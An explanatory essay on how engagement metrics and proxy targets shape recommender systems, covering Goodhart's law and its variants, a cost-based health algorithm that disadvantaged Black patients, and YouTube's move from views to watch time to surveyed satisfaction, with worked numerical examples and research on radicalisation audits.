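# How data and metrics steer technology: what platforms optimise for and what happens when the measure is wrong

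## How data and a metric decide what a system does

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a large stock of posts, videos, products or advertisements, and puts them in order. Amazon introduced the first widely known one in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Social media companies mostly adopted them in the 2010s. Recommender systems now fill Facebook's feed, YouTube's sidebar and TikTok's For You page. Advertising systems use closely related methods, and companies that tune chatbots on users' ratings use many of the same parts.

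What such a system shows depends on data and a metric. The data is mainly a log of what users did with everything the system showed them before. The metric is a number computed from recorded behaviour or from answers to questions, such as clicks, minutes watched or survey ratings. Once a company sets its software or staff to raise a metric, or a weighted mix of several, that becomes the target. The target is nearly always a proxy, a number used in place of something that matters but is hard to measure, such as whether people are glad they opened the app.

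The software between the data and the metric matters less than people tend to assume. Rival platforms use similar ranking methods, which their engineers describe to one another at conferences. An engineer can create a different product by changing only the metric and keeping the same data and software.

### The optimisation loop

The process starts with a log of what the user does after each item the app shows, such as clicking, liking, replying, watching for forty seconds or scrolling on. The industry calls these individual recorded actions engagement. The Institute estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, on videos averaging 20 seconds, and skips half of them, leaves a record covering more than half a million videos. A user's age or sex adds little to a record of that size, and a model can often infer such things from the behaviour.

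Engineers then train a model on the log to predict how a user will react to an item, based on how people with similar histories reacted to similar items. The classic technique, matrix factorisation, gives each user and each item a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100 entries long. To predict a score, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The entries have no preset meaning. Training adjusts them until the predicted scores roughly match the reactions in the log, and one entry may turn out to track something like comedy versus drama. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes today's neural networks as keeping the same geometry, with one network turning the user into a list of numbers, another doing the same for the item, and closeness between the lists indicating likely interest.

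These predictions are individually poor. Users engage with less than 1% of recommendations on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok, the outlier. But the predictions are good enough, when averaged over millions of people, to shift what a whole population sees.

Companies care more about retention, meaning whether people keep coming back over weeks or months, than about engagement. But retention takes a long time to measure, and nobody can tell which of the thousand posts a user saw in March kept her on the app until June. Platforms can measure engagement for every item within seconds. According to the Institute, this is why almost every social platform ranks mainly by engagement.

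A post can draw several kinds of action, so someone has to decide how much each one counts. The usual ranking score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

The model estimates the probabilities, and people set the weights by hand, as they did for Facebook's 2018 formula. The weights reflect the company's opinion of what makes a good post. Scoring every post for every user would take too long, so a cruder program first narrows the posts to a few hundred candidates. The system scores and sorts those, then makes some adjustments, for example so that one prolific friend does not fill the page. The order matters because people stop reading before they reach the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

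Staff continually change all of this, and they use A/B tests to decide which changes to keep. An A/B test gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares their metrics. Suppose a team wants to try a new weight on replies. It gives the new version to a random 1% of users, leaves another random 1% on the old one, and after two weeks compares the minutes watched or the number of days each group opened the app. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. If the company's chosen metric rose, the team releases the new version to everybody. Greg Linden (2023), in *Book excerpt: Metrics chasing engagement*, quotes YouTube engineers on how live experiments let them detect "subtle changes in click-through rate, watch time" and much else. Linden, who worked on Amazon's early recommender, stresses the people as much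 as the software, because teams whose bonuses and promotions depend on a number will find ways to raise it.

So the target affects both the formula that sorts the posts and the experiments that decide which formula is kept. Selecting by experiment can lead to an outcome nobody intended. For example, a team that tries forty small changes and keeps the six that increased minutes watched may end up with a feed full of quarrels.

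Users react to whatever the surviving version shows them, and the system logs their reactions as new training data. This feedback loop makes small distortions grow. De Pasquale and colleagues list several of these distortions. An item the system never shows gets no clicks, which looks like a lack of interest. An item at the top of the page gets attention because of its position. People who make content adapt as well. Linden describes a writer who notices that one article spread while another didn't, and then writes more like the first.

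Linden also describes a company that used the same tools to pursue a different target. In Instagram's early years, its staff had watched Facebook optimise for time spent and disliked the results. According to Sarah Frier's book *No Filter*, which Linden quotes, they trained their algorithm to maximise the number of posts people made, so it favoured whatever would prompt a user to post. Linden grants that this target also creates a bad incentive, since it could reward spam.

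### What the behaviour log adds

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Netflix, estimated how much data contributes to engagement there. They fitted a statistical model of viewing choices to two million users in the United States and about 7,000 titles, then computed what those users would have watched under other recommenders. Engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12% if it showed everyone the most popular titles, and by 4% if it went back to matrix factorisation, the method it had used ten years earlier.

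If today's viewing is set at 100, random suggestions give 84. Knowing what is popular overall adds 4, using each person's own history with a decade-old method adds another 8, and ten years of better modelling add the last 4. The biggest step comes from using individual records at all. The gain also comes mainly from matching titles to users. A user for whom Netflix picks a title is more likely to watch it than an average user who never sees it recommended. The team attributed 41.9% of that gap to good matching, 6.8% to exposure alone, and the rest to prior taste.

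These figures are a model's estimates, because Netflix did not switch two million people to random suggestions. The team tested the model against a real experiment in which Netflix randomly raised or lowered the share of recommendations from different categories. The model's predictions of what viewers would switch to correlated at 0.86 with what they did switch to, so I would trust the rough sizes of the figures.

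The figure measures engagement, which here means watching a title for a set number of minutes. Zielnicki and colleagues argue that engagement goes along with retention, and so with value to Netflix, but they decline to make precise claims about value to viewers. Someone who watches more because the suggestions fit may be better served, or may only be spending more time watching.

### One set of predictions, three rankings

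Two posts compete for the top of one person's feed. Post A might be a photograph and Post B a provocative remark. The model predicts that the person will like Post A with probability 0.10 and reply to it with probability 0.01. For Post B, the probabilities are 0.04 for a like and 0.06 for a reply. Sixty percent of viewers call Post A worth their time, and 30% say the same of Post B.

| Ranking rule | Post A | Post B | On top |
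|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and replies count equally | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10 | A |
| A reply counts 15 times as much as a like | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 | 0.04 + 0.90 = 0.94 | B |
| Share who call it worth their time | 0.60 | 0.30 | A |

Only the weight on replies changed between the top two rows. The log, the model and its predictions stayed the same. The posts tie when a reply counts 1.2 times as much as a like. Any higher weight puts B on top, and at 15 it leads by a wide margin.

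The bottom row uses a stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked, as opposed to what their behaviour suggests. Few users answer surveys, so a platform that ranks this way has to predict everyone else's answers from far less data than clicks provide.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

People noticed the problem with using measures as targets long before platforms ranked posts. In the early 1970s several central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had moved steadily with it. In most cases the relationship broke down. The British economist Charles Goodhart concluded in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist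 Marilyn Strathern on the audit of British universities.

Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) applied to social statistics in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort what it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's statement concerns a correlation that breaks down, and Campbell's law adds that people have reasons to manipulate the number.

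Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), an updated reprint of a 1975 essay, looks at the same problem from a manager's perspective. In its best example, an insurance company wanted surgical claims paid accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Customers who got too little complained, and those who got too much usually kept quiet, so new clerks soon learned the office rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr partly blames managers' fascination with simple, "objective" criteria. The essay collects cases and doesn't test anything, but the insurance case closely resembles online advertising. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay suggests that ads showing earwax or toenail fungus persist because so few people click on any ad that 0.1% clicking out of morbid curiosity counts as a success. Clicks don't record the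 people who leave in disgust, just as complaints didn't record the overpaid customers.

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, applied these older warnings to machine learning. Training a model means adjusting it to improve a number, so in their view the measure is by definition the target, and better software only makes the optimisation more efficient. They also argue that online, short-term measures such as clicks displace long-term ones such as trust because they are easier to collect. Companies also collect their data inside products built to be hard to put down, so a click is weak evidence of what the person would choose elsewhere.

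Their modest remedies are to watch several metrics at once, listen to qualitative accounts, and involve the people the system affects. One of their cases shows why a second measure helps. When England's health service set waiting-time targets for emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled operations to free up staff, or kept patients queuing in ambulances. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were.

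### Four kinds of failure

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use "Goodhart's law" for any case where optimisation destroys the statistical link between a goal and its proxy. They sort these cases into four kinds, but acknowledge that the categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

*Regressional* failure is the most ordinary kind. Anyone who selects by an imperfect metric also selects for its errors. If a news site tries a thousand headlines for an hour each and keeps the one with the most clicks, the winner is probably good but probably also had a lucky hour, so its click rate will fall afterwards.

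*Extremal* failure comes from pushing a metric beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Someone who watches forty minutes of video a night may well enjoy it more than someone who watches ten. But six hours of viewing may reflect insomnia, or autoplay running in an empty room. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

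In *causal* failure, the metric is correlated with the goal, but raising the metric doesn't advance the goal. For example, satisfied users open an app often. Sending more notifications will increase opens, but there is no reason to expect it to make users more satisfied, just as changing pupils' grades doesn't help them learn.

*Adversarial* failure happens when other people learn what the metric is and exploit it for their own ends. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist whom Linden quotes, described how bad actors copied posts that had done well and republished them, because a post tends to get a similar score the second time. Sellers of fake reviews and fake followers also exploit metrics. Manheim and Garrabrant put Campbell's law in this category.

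The kinds often occur together. It is useful to tell them apart mainly because they need different fixes. For example, a longer test will show that a headline did well by luck, but it won't stop a spammer.

### Noise alone does little harm

A short calculation shows how mild the regressional kind can be. Suppose each item has a true value V to the user, and the metric reports M = V + e, where e is error. Let V and e be independent and normally distributed around zero, with equal variance. Now an item scores 4. V and e together make 4, and since they have the same distribution, each on average contributes half. The item's expected value is 2. In general,

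expected V at score m = m × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e)),

which here is m / 2.

The metric overstates the expected value of every high-scoring item by a factor of two. A platform that cares about value should still put the highest scores on top, because an item scoring 6 has an expected value of 3 and an item scoring 4 has an expected value of 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of error the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule supplies the correction. Here the correction halves every score, which leaves the order unchanged. The order changes only when some scores are noisier than others. If the item scoring 4 has three times the usual error variance, perhaps because only a few people rated it, its expected value drops to 1, and an item scoring 3 with the usual error overtakes it at 1.5.

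Much depends on the assumption that the error is normally distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same equation with other kinds of error. With normal error, they find only a very weak Goodhart effect. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are much more common than enormous true values, the metric and the goal correlate negatively among the top scorers. This might happen on a platform where a few posts go hugely viral for reasons unrelated to their worth. The theory also assumes that value and error are independent, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out a version without that assumption. The assumption easily fails on a platform, because an insult that draws replies can also make the post a waste of time.

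### When raising the metric lowers the value

Suppose a producer who responds to the metric has 10 units of effort to split between quality q and bait b. The metric is q + 2b, because bait gets more reaction per unit of effort. The value to the audience is q − b.

| Quality q | Bait b | Metric q + 2b | Value q − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

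Each unit of effort she moves from quality to bait raises the metric by 1 and lowers the value by 2. If she maximises the metric, she ends in the bottom row, where her score has doubled and the value has fallen from 10 to −10, even though the example includes no noise.

A metric could look reliable in data from before it became a target. Suppose producers used to put 80% of their effort into quality and 20% into bait out of habit, and differed only in how hard they worked. For total effort T, the metric would be 1.2T and the value 0.6T. An analyst would find a perfect correlation, conclude that the metric was an excellent proxy for value, and recommend rewarding it. But the correlation held because producers had no reason to change their mix of quality and bait.

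The damage also depends on how much bait adds to the score per unit of effort. As long as it adds less than quality does, the flawed proxy does no harm in this example. If the metric had been q + 0.5b, bait would still have raised the score despite being harmful, but the producer would have scored highest by putting all their effort into quality.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world in which a person values every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. An optimiser maximises a proxy that counts only some of the attributes. They prove that if the optimiser raises the proxy until the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute that counts,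 and raise the proxy further, so the state would not be final.

That need not be a disaster, as the pair acknowledge, because the minimum might be tolerable. Their main theorem gives conditions under which it is not. It assumes that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that endless gains in one attribute cannot make up for an endless fall in another. If an omitted attribute also has room to fall far enough, maximising the proxy drives utility below any given level.

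Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality of engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and quality of engagement in their proxy. If all four attributes start at 5, utility is 20. Maximising the proxy raises revenue and quality of engagement to about 7.1 each and, if attributes cannot fall below zero, reduces diversity and well-being to zero, so utility falls to about 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, which starts with high diversity and well-being, utility rises for a while before it falls, so an early A/B test would have shown an improvement.

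The theorem assumes that the proxy stays fixed and that optimisation runs to the end. Real companies revise their metrics, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer who updates the proxy at regular intervals can, at least in theory, keep improving the outcome.

### Predicting cost in place of illness

A study of American health care shows how a target can decide who gets served. Health systems run programmes of extra help for patients with complex needs, and many use software to choose the patients. They want to predict future need, but their records contain costs, so they can predict future cost instead. This seems a sensible proxy because sick people are expensive to treat.

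Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used commercial product that made this substitution and affected millions of patients. Black patients had less access to care, so the system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, and software that predicted spending gave them lower scores. At any given score they were considerably sicker. Among the patients whom it rated very high-risk, Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. (That is the effect of closing the gap, which is a different thing from the measured result of retraining the software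 on a new target.)

Nobody gamed this metric, and even software that predicted cost perfectly could have chosen the wrong people. Thomas and Uminsky describe a milder version of the problem. Researchers looking for predictors of stroke in medical records found that accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy were among the strongest. None of these causes strokes, but they are all recorded in people who go to the doctor, and only those people get a stroke diagnosis on file.

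Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) describes its predictions as much fairer and more accurate. The same paper notes the original team's caveat that they studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre and that other installations may behave differently. The published study did not name the product or its developer. Eight large insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to Scientific American.

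The medical literature now calls this error label bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) tells reviewers to ask whether what a model predicts is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. It is less clear how often anyone asks. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023), an organisation that pays for care told researchers that it used algorithms in almost every part of its business, from care management to marketing. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) reported that the field still had no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models already in use.

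## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to rated satisfaction

YouTube has optimised first for views, then for time spent watching, and then for time that viewers say they valued. Its managers and engineers have explained each change publicly, but most of the figures on what the changes achieved come from YouTube itself.

### Views and misleading thumbnails

When YouTube began building its recommender in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page. Few people watched those videos, according to *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), by Cristos Goodrow, a senior engineer at YouTube. Most viewing came from searches and shared links. YouTube developed its search results and suggested videos to drive views.

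A view starts with a click, and people decide whether to click based on only the video's title and thumbnail, the small picture that advertises it. A producer could therefore gain as much from a misleading thumbnail as from a better video. YouTube admitted this in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, its 2012 announcement of a new target, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as the example.

Goodrow describes a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video that seems to show the match and finds a person in a bedroom talking about it. The next suggestion is another fan talking. If he tries four of these videos before he finds the footage, YouTube records five views, when a system that served him well would have recorded one.

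In 2012 YouTube changed its search results and suggestions to favour videos that increased viewers' time on the site, counting the next video and any later ones in the same visit. Goodrow writes that views immediately fell by 20%. In its announcement, YouTube summed up the early results as "less clicking, more watching" and reported that total viewing time rose at once and kept rising. Neither post gives the size of that rise or any figure for retention. The drop in views is consistent with people wasting fewer clicks, but it doesn't show how much happier they were.

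YouTube inferred viewers' happiness from how much they watched: "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". The company also had a commercial reason to favour watch time. In the same announcement, it pointed out that households still watched several hours of television a day, and that more viewing meant more revenue for YouTube's partners.

Some producers had already started shortening their videos so that a larger share of viewers would reach the end, and others were making them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that this might well backfire.

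### Predicting seconds watched

Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described how YouTube turned watch time into a ranking score. One neural network picked candidate videos and another scored them. The Morning Paper's summary, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), quotes the engineers as saying they "rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction". They had to work from noisy data on users' behaviour, and judged watch time a better guide than clicks because ranking by clicks often promoted deceptive videos that people abandoned.

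The scoring network had to predict how many seconds of viewing YouTube would get, on average, from each impression, meaning each time it shows a video's thumbnail to somebody. Most impressions get no click and so no viewing at all. The engineers used a variant of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. Logistic regression learns odds, the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. In the variant, an impression without a click counts once, and an impression with a click counts as many times as the seconds the person then watched. A click followed by five minutes of viewing therefore has the weight of 300 ordinary clicks, and the odds become

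odds = total seconds watched / number of impressions without a click.

Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos 1,000 times. Video 1 gets 20 clicks, and each viewer watches for 300 seconds. Video 2 has a more enticing thumbnail and gets 60 clicks, but each viewer leaves after 30 seconds.

| | Video 1 | Video 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 20 | 60 |
| Total seconds watched | 6,000 | 1,800 |
| Impressions without a click | 980 | 940 |
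| Learned odds | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| True average seconds per impression | 6.0 | 1.8 |

Video 2 leads by three to one on clicks, but Video 1 leads by more than three to one on watch time. The learned odds are close enough to the true averages to put the videos in the right order.

Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) give the general relation in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*. If a is the true average number of seconds per impression and c is the share of impressions that get a click, the learned odds equal a / (1 − c). When c is around 1%, the odds overstate a by about 1%. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* uses simulated data to show that the approximation depends on clicks being rare. When one impression in a thousand led to a click, the learned figure was within about 0.1% of the true average. When half of them did,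 the model learned 12.6 seconds, although the true average was 6.3.

The new score made thumbnails less important, but they still mattered. Average seconds per impression is the click rate multiplied by the seconds watched per click, so a producer can raise it by increasing either one. Suppose the maker of Video 1 switches to a misleading thumbnail, which triples the clicks to 60, but disappointed viewers leave after 100 seconds instead of 300. The total is still 6,000 seconds and the true average is still 6.0. A misleading thumbnail lowers the score only if it reduces the watch time per click by a larger factor than it increases clicks. Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017) quotes the engineers as saying that they constantly adjusted the final ranking objective through live A/B tests, and that it was generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression.

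Watch time also favours long videos, because someone mildly interested in a long video can easily watch for longer than someone who loves a short one. Zhan and colleagues documented this bias at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. Over 11 months in which the app aimed to increase watch time, it showed long videos more and more, and a feedback loop strengthened the bias. The researchers corrected for it by comparing each view with other views of videos of similar length. In a 24-hour live test, their method raised watch time by 0.746% over the baseline, on a platform where a typical improvement is about 0.1%. The old model had been recommending long videos to people who did not want them, which reduced watch time as well as serving viewers badly.

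That evidence is from Kuaishou, and YouTube disputes that its own system pushes longer videos. Todd Beaupré, its senior director of growth and discovery, said in a September 2026 interview that people now watch on televisions and want longer videos there, and that the recommender responds to that demand. PPC Land, a marketing news site, pointed out that he offered no data and that nobody outside the company can separate the effect of viewers' demand from that of YouTube's product decisions.

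### A billion hours a day

In 2013 YouTube set what it called a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016 (Dinzeo, 2026, *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*). The 2012 announcement had put viewing at over 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million a day, so the goal meant growing more than sevenfold. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) cites YouTube's 2017 statement that it had reached a billion hours a day.

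Recommendations accounted for a growing share of YouTube watch time, rising from 40% in early 2014 to 70% about three years later, according to company figures in Arab News. These figures don't show how much of that viewing would have happened anyway, for example through searches.

Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, reported that YouTube uses its main metrics as targets for most business and technical decisions, including how it pays staff. Critics inside and outside the company told them that the focus on watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

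The goal came up again in February 2026, when a Los Angeles jury heard a young woman's claim that YouTube and Meta had harmed her mental health. The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) reports that her lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned Goodrow, by then a vice president of engineering. Lanier showed him company documents that treated viewer engagement as a priority, and others that referred to outside research on the harm of watching too much. He took Goodrow through features YouTube had added, such as autoplay, and told the jurors that Goodrow's pay rose with the share price. ABA Journal's *YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6 hours daily* adds that some of the internal documents discussed the platform's addictive features.

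Goodrow answered that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time" and that it aims to give people the most value. He said the company regards endless scrolling as a failure, because it means the recommender has not found what the person wants, and he pointed to its viewing timers and break reminders. His answer is hard to reconcile with the 2012 announcement that YouTube suggested the videos that would increase viewing time, but it fits the company's later targets better. The testimony and documents are good evidence of what YouTube wanted and what its staff discussed, but they can't show how the billion-hour goal affected the average viewer. YouTube has appealed the jury's March verdict (Huamani, 2026, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform*).

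### Time that viewers rate highly

By the mid-2010s, some YouTube engineers doubted that watching for an hour meant the hour was well spent. Jim McFadden, who worked on recommendations, said in a story carried by Arab News that he had watched a commencement speech by the writer David Foster Wallace and thought it was really good, but there was "nothing really in our data about how much I like this". He worried that many people felt their nightly hours of sports highlights and comedy clips were a waste.

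YouTube began surveying nearly 10% of its users about the videos they watched. One version of the questionnaire asked whether a video from the past week had been "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst". YouTube fed the answers into its recommender and gave less weight to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because people press them for varied reasons.

In Goodrow's 2021 account, viewers answer the survey by giving a video one to five stars. YouTube uses the ratings to calculate "valued watchtime", which counts only the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars. It trains a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would respond. Staff keep some of the real answers out of the training and check the model's predictions against them.

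The two videos from before can show what difference this makes. Suppose Video 1 keeps promising a revelation that never arrives, and only 20% of its viewers would give it four or five stars. Video 2 is a short, useful answer to a question, and 80% would. If people who like a video and people who don't watch it for equally long, the three targets give these results:

| Target | Video 1 | Video 2 | On top |
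|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per 1,000 impressions | 20 | 60 | 2 |
| Seconds watched per impression | 6.0 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Valued seconds per impression | 1.2 | 1.44 | 2 |

Under the watch-time measure, the 30-second visits to Video 2 had counted as a sign of disappointment, although these viewers had got what they came for. YouTube's real system combines predicted survey answers with clicks, watch time, shares, likes and dislikes, rather than ranking by valued watchtime alone. Goodrow says the importance of each signal depends on the user. If somebody shares every video they watch, including those they rate at one star, their shares count for little.

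### Who answers, and what the answer misses

The prediction model learns from people who chose to respond, and they differ from those who didn't. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, studied a large, unnamed recommender at Google. Users answered only about 2% of its satisfaction surveys, and were more likely to answer when they were more satisfied.

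Suppose 1,000 satisfied and 1,000 dissatisfied viewers each receive a survey, and 3% of the satisfied reply but only 1% of the dissatisfied. The company gets 30 good ratings and 10 bad ones, and concludes that 75% of viewers are satisfied when only 50% are. To correct this, the researchers trained a second model to predict how likely each viewer was to respond, and weighted each answer by one divided by that probability. In the example, each good rating would count about 33 times and each bad one 100 times, which brings both groups back to 1,000.

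In live A/B tests, the correction reduced viewing that users found dissatisfying, with the largest gains among those who rarely answer surveys. It can't remove all of the bias, because the second model predicts who will respond from what the company knows about the user, the item and the setting, and can't account for any reason for not responding that those records don't reflect. The researchers also capped the weights, because a few very large ones would have made the model unstable.

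Adjusting for viewers who don't answer surveys does not correct for the bias of fans who do. Bergen and Shaw note that loyal viewers of stars such as Logan Paul, whose videos troubled advertisers, tend to click "like" and give very positive survey answers. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told them that Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on its five latest videos. Its viewers had chosen the channel and liked it. Ratings can also be distorted downwards, as when crowds of viewers clicked "dislike" on YouTube's own review of 2018 to protest against company policy.

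The timing of a survey also affects what it measures. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a video platform that shows a short questionnaire under about 0.5% of video views, since asking more often would interrupt people. The answers reflect the immediate experience of the current video. Someone can honestly give five stars to each of twelve videos and still regret staying up until two in the morning to watch them, but no single rating covers the whole evening. YouTube asks about videos from the past week, which allows a little more distance, but it still asks about one video at a time.

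A rating also does not measure whether a video is true. YouTube's executives conceded early on that if people rated a video about a faked moon landing among the best they had seen that week, the system would recommend it and similar videos more widely. "People will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things," Goodrow said. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who became a critic of the company, said that users were not asking YouTube "to optimize for truth".

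### Longer horizons

Bergen and Shaw reported in 2019, citing unnamed people familiar with the plans, that YouTube had introduced two more internal metrics over the previous two years. One measured total time on the site, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to favour videos that did something more constructive than hold people's attention. Both affected recommendations, search results, advertising and creators' pay, but the company had not decided how to define quality. YouTube declined to comment on the new metrics and did not say whether it had dropped the old watch-time metric.

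A more detailed account came from Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, who replaced YouTube's hand-designed ranking formula with one that learns to maximise satisfaction over a longer period. Their score asks what a click adds to what would have happened anyway. A person who leaves the page without clicking may still go to the home page and find something good there. In simplified form,

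score = P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) × (future value after a click − future value after leaving).

Suppose leaving is worth 8 points of future satisfaction for a viewer. Video X would be worth 10 points and gets a click in 80% of the cases where she either clicks or leaves. Video Y would be worth 14 and gets a click in 50% of them. Multiplying each video's value by its click rate ranks X first, by 8.0 to 7.0. Subtracting the value of leaving before multiplying gives X a score of 0.8 × (10 − 8) = 1.6 and Y a score of 0.5 × (14 − 8) = 3.0, so Y ranks first. The viewer gains little from X because she would have been nearly as well off leaving.

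Wu and colleagues tested this on live users by removing the subtraction. Satisfaction credited to recommendations on the watch page, where people see suggestions next to the video they are playing, rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. A team responsible only for the watch page would have counted the worse version as an improvement.

The full system raised YouTube's satisfaction metric by 0.21% over the old formula at its first launch, and a better model of clicking and leaving added another 0.66%. YouTube defined the metric and measured the gains itself. The system learns from the past few days of viewing, and the tests lasted about a week, so "long-term" in the paper means much less than the months it might take a person to regret a habit.

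YouTube's public statements have since put even less emphasis on any single metric. Beaupré said in 2025 that the company uses likes, dislikes and surveys to find out how viewers "feel about the time they're spending", according to Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025). In the September 2026 interview he described the aim as long-term value to the user, judged by whether people return and feel that the platform delivered. "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value," he said. The weight of each metric varies by person and device. Time spent may matter more on a television, and a like may be more informative on a phone, where it is easier to give.

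An aim this flexible is harder to game, but also harder for outsiders to check. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, cited a 2019 paper by Google engineers in arguing that YouTube still put engagement ahead of people's well-being despite its talk of satisfaction. PPC Land made a related complaint about the 2026 interview, in which a YouTube employee asked the questions on a company-run channel.

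### What audits found about extreme videos

The best-known accusation against YouTube is that it leads people step by step towards extremism. In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suggested that its recommender promoted increasingly extreme content because this maximised engagement. Researchers have since tested the idea in several ways, and *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) reviews their results.

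Some researchers audit YouTube's recommendations by starting from a set of videos, recording what YouTube suggests alongside them, and mapping where the suggestions lead. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020) did this on a large scale and showed that users could reach extremist content by following recommendations. Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev had concluded nearly the opposite in 2019, finding that the recommender tended to favour mainstream media over radical or fringe channels.

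Other researchers study what real people watch. *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (2021) used a large set of browsing records and found that most viewers of extreme videos reached them directly or through links on other sites. Later work also found that people reached such videos mainly through subscriptions and outside links, and less often through the algorithm.

Audits by random clicking and records of people's browsing can both be right, and researchers in 2023 named the combination of their findings the "amplification paradox". Suppose one in every 20 recommendations points to an extreme video. A program that clicks at random for ten steps has about a 40% chance of hitting at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A person who sees the same recommendations but has no taste for such videos might pick one only once in a thousand clicks, so her chance over ten steps is about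 1%. The audit measures what YouTube recommends. Browsing records also reflect what people choose to watch, so they are the better guide to how many viewers end up watching extreme material. But they can understate the recommender's part if someone first found a channel through a recommendation and later visited it directly.

Audits also disagree about how much a user's past matters. *A Survey of Information Disorder on Video-Sharing Platforms* (2025) concludes from studies of conspiracy videos that filter bubbles form through recommendations and watch history, while personal attributes have little influence. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender* built up a history of unwanted videos and then tried to clear it, and found that neither step much changed the suggestions beside a playing video. It also surveyed 300 American adults who use YouTube and found that 44% did not know the "Not interested"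 button existed, so many people who dislike what they see are not using the most direct way to say so. Those who knew about the button rated its effectiveness 3.42 out of 5.

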